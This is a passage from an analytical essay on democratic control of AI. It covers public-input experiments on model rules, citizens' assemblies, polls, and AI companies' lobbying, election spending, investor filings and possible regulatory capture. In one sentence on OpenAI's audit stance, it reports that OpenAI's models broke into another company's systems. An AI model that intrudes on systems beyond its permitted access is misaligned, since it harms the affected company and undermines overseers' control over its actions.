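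The Anthropic experiment came closest to letting the public write a model's rules. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited a sample of Americans to draft another one using Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, cast 38,252 votes and formed two main opinion groups. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups.

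About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers then trained one small model on each document. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Public input therefore did not make the model less capable, at least at that size.

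But Anthropic's staff and their partners screened the statements, merged duplicates and turned the remaining ones into instructions for training. Anthropic did not sell the resulting model, though it later added one of the principles, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3.

Meta's forum put more effort into informing participants. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed them before and after the discussions to see how their views changed. In the DeepMind study, an AI system drafted statements that groups with differing views could support, and participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Such systems could make deliberation cheaper, but whoever trains them could also bias the wording.

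None of these exercises was binding on the company that ran or paid for it. OpenAI's 2025 survey directly affected its rules for models, but OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept.

Meta has twice gone further on its social networks. From 2009 Facebook, as the company was then called, let users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30 percent of them took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 of its billion users voted, less than 0.1 percent, and 88 percent of those voters opposed the proposed changes. The company went ahead and abolished the votes. Since 2020 Meta's Oversight Board has made binding decisions on individual posts, but Meta only has to reply to its advice on general policy. An AI company could at least accept the same duty and explain publicly each time it rejected a forum's recommendation.

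### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly avoids the turnout problem by choosing a small group at random, as courts choose jurors, and giving it time to study an issue. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 residents to propose a new voting system and promised to hold a referendum on their proposal. The residents worked for 11 months. Almost 58 percent of voters backed their proposal, just short of the 60 percent the government required.

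A government's promise to act on a citizens' assembly's proposals matters as much as the assembly itself. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron told a French convention of 150 citizens that he would pass on its climate proposals "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 outright, and his government weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

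In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI, but they could only advise. A law might create a binding version, in which 150 residents would hear from developers, independent testers and critics, then decide what level of risk would keep a model off the market. Their standard would take effect unless two-thirds of the legislature rejected it within 60 days, and a regulator would then apply it to each model.

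Such an assembly could still be manipulated, because officials choose its question and expert witnesses, and 150 people are easier to lobby than an electorate. An independent body could pick the witnesses instead, and the law could ban private contact with members. Voters also cannot punish randomly chosen members for a bad decision, which is a good reason to give elected legislators the last word.

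### Why neither companies nor governments can hold AI alone

Amodei wants companies and governments to check each other. He recalls that the East India Company took on some functions of a state, and that powerful American firms captured parts of government in the late 19th century. A company with far better AI than anyone else might do the same, and he fears that a government with that AI could entrench itself. Giving either side full control of such AI would therefore remove the main check on that side.

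This is a good argument for dividing power, but divided power is not enough for democratic control, because a company and a government can also cooperate at the public's expense. A developer might supply surveillance tools in return for lenient rules, and if the deal were secret, neither side would have a reason to expose it. Legislators, courts, journalists and voters need powers that do not depend on conflict between the company and the executive.

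Amodei makes the unusual suggestion that anyone facing adverse government action should have a right to AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them. This would help people contest decisions. If a tax office built its case with a frontier model, the taxpayer could use an equally capable model to respond. The taxpayer would still need to see the evidence, which the model could not supply.

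The public is entitled to decide which risks from AI to accept, with experts' estimates to inform it. A common objection to giving the public more power is that voters lack expertise. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a vote would not settle that question. But suppose experts agreed that a model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 while speeding up cancer research. Biologists can estimate those odds, but they cannot determine from biology alone whether everyone else should accept the trade.

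Democratic decisions are also slow. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and British Columbia's 11 months would be long enough for a developer to release several models. The public therefore cannot vote on each model, but it can set standards in advance, let officials apply them quickly and review their decisions afterwards. Emergency powers could lapse after a month unless a court or legislature renewed them. Setting standards in advance works less well for dangers nobody foresaw, because officials would have to act first and the public could only judge them later.

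The complaint that national votes exclude foreigners is harder to answer. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, but their government has authority over most of the leading Western developers. Even a fully democratic decision in Washington could cut off a hospital in Kenya, or expose people there to a risk they never accepted. Giving foreign governments votes, as Forethought's consortium would, helps only if those governments represent their people.

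Random selection could be used to consult people directly. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery, and the Collective Intelligence Project now regularly surveys about 1,000 people in dozens of countries on AI. Neither has any legal power over a company. A modest first step would be to let foreign users and governments submit evidence to an American regulator and appeal against decisions that affect them.

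### What polls say

Americans mostly want more regulation of AI. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

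The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 88 percent of people in a British survey thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Respondents did not have to judge whether the harm was serious or had been correctly identified, which are the points on which companies and regulators would disagree.

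None of these questions was about ownership, so the answers don't show whether people want public shares in AI companies. Wording would matter even more in a poll on ownership. Someone might support "a share of AI profits for every citizen" but oppose "government ownership of half of OpenAI", although Senator Sanders's bill would do both. A useful poll would have separate questions on the income from shares, the voting rights and the power to stop a release. It would also specify who would hold that power, since people may trust an independent regulator with it but not the president.

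## Lobbying and election spending compared with stated positions

In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to a political group. The announcement cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and added, "We agree." Anyone can check such a statement against the bills the company supports or opposes, its lobbying reports, the election campaigns it funds and the risks it describes to investors.

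Timing matters in these comparisons because support helps a bill more before the vote than after the governor signs it. Amendments also matter because a company can endorse a bill after legislators remove the parts it disliked.

### The record on five measures

The table covers the vetoed California bill of 2024, the three state laws and Senator Cruz's failed moratorium on state AI laws. (A dash marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean that the company was neutral.)

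| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Moratorium (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an easier way to comply, later backed it | Backed it by the time of signing | Backed | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed before the vote | Criticised at first, later backed it | Backed | Opposed |
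| Google | Opposed | – | – | – | Lobbyists urged senators to pass it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after signing | – | – | Lobbyists urged senators to pass it |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | Lobbyists urged senators to pass it |

SB 1047 was a strong test of what companies wanted because it contained binding duties and needed only the governor's signature to become law. OpenAI had asked Congress for AI licensing a year earlier, but it opposed the bill and said the rules should be federal.

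Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency and to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic "publicly opposed" the bill, which fits its position on the July version but not on the final one.

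In 2024 Anthropic wanted to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, but in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model in advance. Amodei says the risks were too unclear in 2024 for a well-targeted law. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that had simply found the earlier bill inconvenient would also give it.

Amodei also says Anthropic helped to pass all three state laws. It endorsed SB 53 a few days before the legislature voted. Its support for the RAISE Act was less consistent. Jack Clark, one of its founders, publicly criticised the size of the fines in June 2025, but Anthropic supported the act by December, when New York's governor agreed to sign a version closer to California's law.

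In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal testing centre. OpenAI had already done both. Newsom signed SB 53 without this concession, and OpenAI then welcomed the law.

Meta's position on the RAISE Act is unclear, but the AI Alliance, a trade group that Meta and IBM founded, campaigned against the bill. A trade group's view is weak evidence about any one member, because members often disagree.

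The press reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing senators to pass the moratorium. Tech Oversight, a campaign group, says that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all want "blanket" preemption. That overstates what OpenAI's current platform calls for, which is to displace only state rules on frontier safety.

### Federal lobbying

Companies must tell Congress every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects they discussed. They do not have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, so the reports don't show whether a company spent money to strengthen a safety rule or to defeat it.

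| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | About $13.1 million |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | About $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million from April to June |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Less than $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2026 totals for Meta and Alphabet combine first-quarter figures from Fortune (2026) with second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The half-year totals for Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The Digi.no article gives a lower figure for Google, about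 $6.5 million, probably because Alphabet reports through several subsidiaries.

Meta spent more than twice as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined in the first half of 2026, but not all of that went toward AI, because Meta also lobbies on social media and children's safety. Anthropic's lobbying spending is growing fast from a low base. It spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

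Lobbying spending kept rising after June. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in those months at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the previous quarter. That increase implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The two watchdogs evidently count differently, so POGO's total cannot be used to extend the table.

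### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

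| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network | $40 million in two gifts | The company's |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | His own |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, technology investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Their own |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | At least $25 million | Their own |
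| Meta | Its own committees for state elections | About $65 million planned | The company's |

News reports often don't distinguish a company's donations from those of its executives. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI", but the donor in the later report is Brockman. The law treats the two as separate donors, and an executive may disagree with his employer. In practice, Brockman is harder to separate from OpenAI, because he also signed the White House accord on its behalf and co-wrote its November essay on limiting superintelligence.

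Anthropic's second $20 million came in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. The February announcement contains no such condition, so the restriction may apply only to the July donation. Such a restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group can use Anthropic's money for policy advertising and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

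Public First Action's aims closely match Anthropic's platform. They include transparency rules, chip export controls, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. In July, the group also began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Meta's political committees work on state elections. In 2025 the company created one for California, with $20 million, and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. By February 2026, press reports put Meta's planned spending at $65 million. This focus on state races fits Meta's opposition to state AI laws.

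The fiercest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, while a Bloomberg report summarised by InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) puts it above $29 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The race showed the widest gap in the 2026 elections between a company's platform and the spending linked to it, because OpenAI's president helped pay for the attacks on Bores although OpenAI says it supports the RAISE Act.

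Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to frighten other legislators. Sledge describes cryptocurrency industry super PACs doing this in 2024 by building up a large fund and punishing candidates who favoured strict rules. But the heavy attention on the New York race seems to have made the AI networks more cautious. By late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

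Most Republicans backed by either network in November's closest races lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That claim is hard to establish, since Democrats did well across the country and Public First's own candidate had lost in New York. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Those donations may make the winners more receptive to the group later, but the wins are not evidence that voters agreed with it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly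 not working.

### What companies tell investors

Because misleading investors is illegal, a company's filings are a useful check on its policy papers. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic tells investors that the rules it advocates could raise its costs, affect when it can release models and slow its growth. It says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds to examine it more closely than less open competitors. It also warns that its political activity could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

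These warnings are consistent with Anthropic's platform, but they are weak evidence of its motives, because no company would tell investors in a public document that it supported a safety rule to hurt its rivals.

There is more tension over automated AI research, one of the four risks in Anthropic's policy framework. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that such research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to fall behind its competitors without it. Anthropic tells investors that it wants industry-wide standards for this use of AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

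No such comparison is possible yet for OpenAI, because the filing it submitted in June for a potential stock market debut is confidential (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Under American rules, OpenAI can keep the document private until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have all warned in annual reports that new AI laws could increase their costs or restrict their products. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that a government demand for a percentage of its revenue could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not face one. Intel warned the same month that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad. OpenAI has itself proposed giving the government a stake in the company. If it does so and then lists its shares, it will have to decide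 whether to issue a similar warning.

### Studies of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve itself at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A captured regulator can therefore impose strict rules, as long as they mainly burden companies other than the ones that influence it.

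In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published a study of regulatory capture in AI policy, based on interviews with 17 experts and a review of earlier research. Fifteen experts described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how often it changes a law.

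Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with researchers. This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of regulatory capture, because officials who are about to regulate an industry have ordinary reasons to talk to it.

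Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by an advocacy group, counts more than $180 million in gifts to AI super PACs and related nonprofits and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But the total includes gifts from individuals as well as companies, and from donors with opposing goals. Leading the Future still did not have the preemption it wanted after spending about $80 million.

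Companies can also influence government outside elections. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Neither fact proves that companies caused a particular decision.

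A better study would collect every amendment that companies and safety groups requested on the state bills and record which ones legislators adopted. The case for capture would be much stronger if legislators mostly accepted the companies' requests and rejected the safety groups' requests, including where independent experts sided with the safety groups.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

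A company's public call for regulation would read the same whether the company fears what its technology could do, expects the rules to hurt its rivals more, or hopes a mild law will prevent a harsh one.

A company's motive for supporting regulation would affect the rest of its conduct. A company mainly worried about AI's risks would accept rules that cost it at least as much as they cost its rivals, and would ask legislators for equally strict rules in private and in public. One that wanted an advantage would favour duties it already meets. If an annual audit cost Anthropic $5 million because it already had the staff, but cost a new competitor $25 million, Anthropic could gain from the rule despite the expense. A company trying to avoid stricter rules would change its position when a tougher bill became likely, and would want the milder law to override the others.

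The evidence of real concern is strongest for **Anthropic**. It endorsed SB 53 before the vote, and its private lobbying seems to go further than its policy paper. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic has been quietly offering legislators a bill that includes a power to block dangerous models, which its June framework listed only as an option. A company that was only pretending to want strict rules would have little reason to ask for stricter ones in private. Lansing, however, sees the bill as an attempt to keep regulation in Anthropic's own hands, and drafting a bill does give a company a chance to shape it.

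Self-interest could also explain some of this record. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis says in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." That motive is most plausible for chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and for safety frameworks, which Anthropic wrote before the law required them. It is less plausible for fines based on global revenue, which would fall on Anthropic as heavily as on OpenAI. The $40 million in political gifts does not establish whether self-interest is the motive, because it equals only about five hours of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

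**OpenAI** fits the third explanation best until 2026. Altman came to Washington in 2023 supporting broad regulation, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). Documents that Time magazine obtained that year show OpenAI telling European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047 and was late to support milder state laws. It supported compulsory audits in 2026, after Illinois had moved to require them but also after OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems. Either fear of a stricter law or fear of the technology could explain that support. There would be better evidence for fear of the technology if OpenAI backed the Senate's blocking clause, or if it kept supporting audits after Congress had stopped threatening anything tougher.

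**Google** opposed SB 1047, and its lobbyists supported the moratorium. It now proposes an industry-funded body with voluntary audits. A company that expected some regulation and preferred to help run it would want this. Hassabis's call for a watchdog with more power is some evidence against this interpretation, but he was speaking for himself.

**Microsoft** proposed licensing data centres in 2023. The plan would have suited a company that already owned many of them, so it is consistent with seeking a commercial advantage as well as with concern about safety. Two years later, Microsoft's lobbyists supported blocking state AI rules without a federal licence to replace them, which is hard to explain as concern about safety.

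**Meta** has rarely asked for strict regulation. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and pays for campaigns against state rules. Its conduct matches its stated views more closely than OpenAI's does, though this doesn't show whether those views are good for the public.
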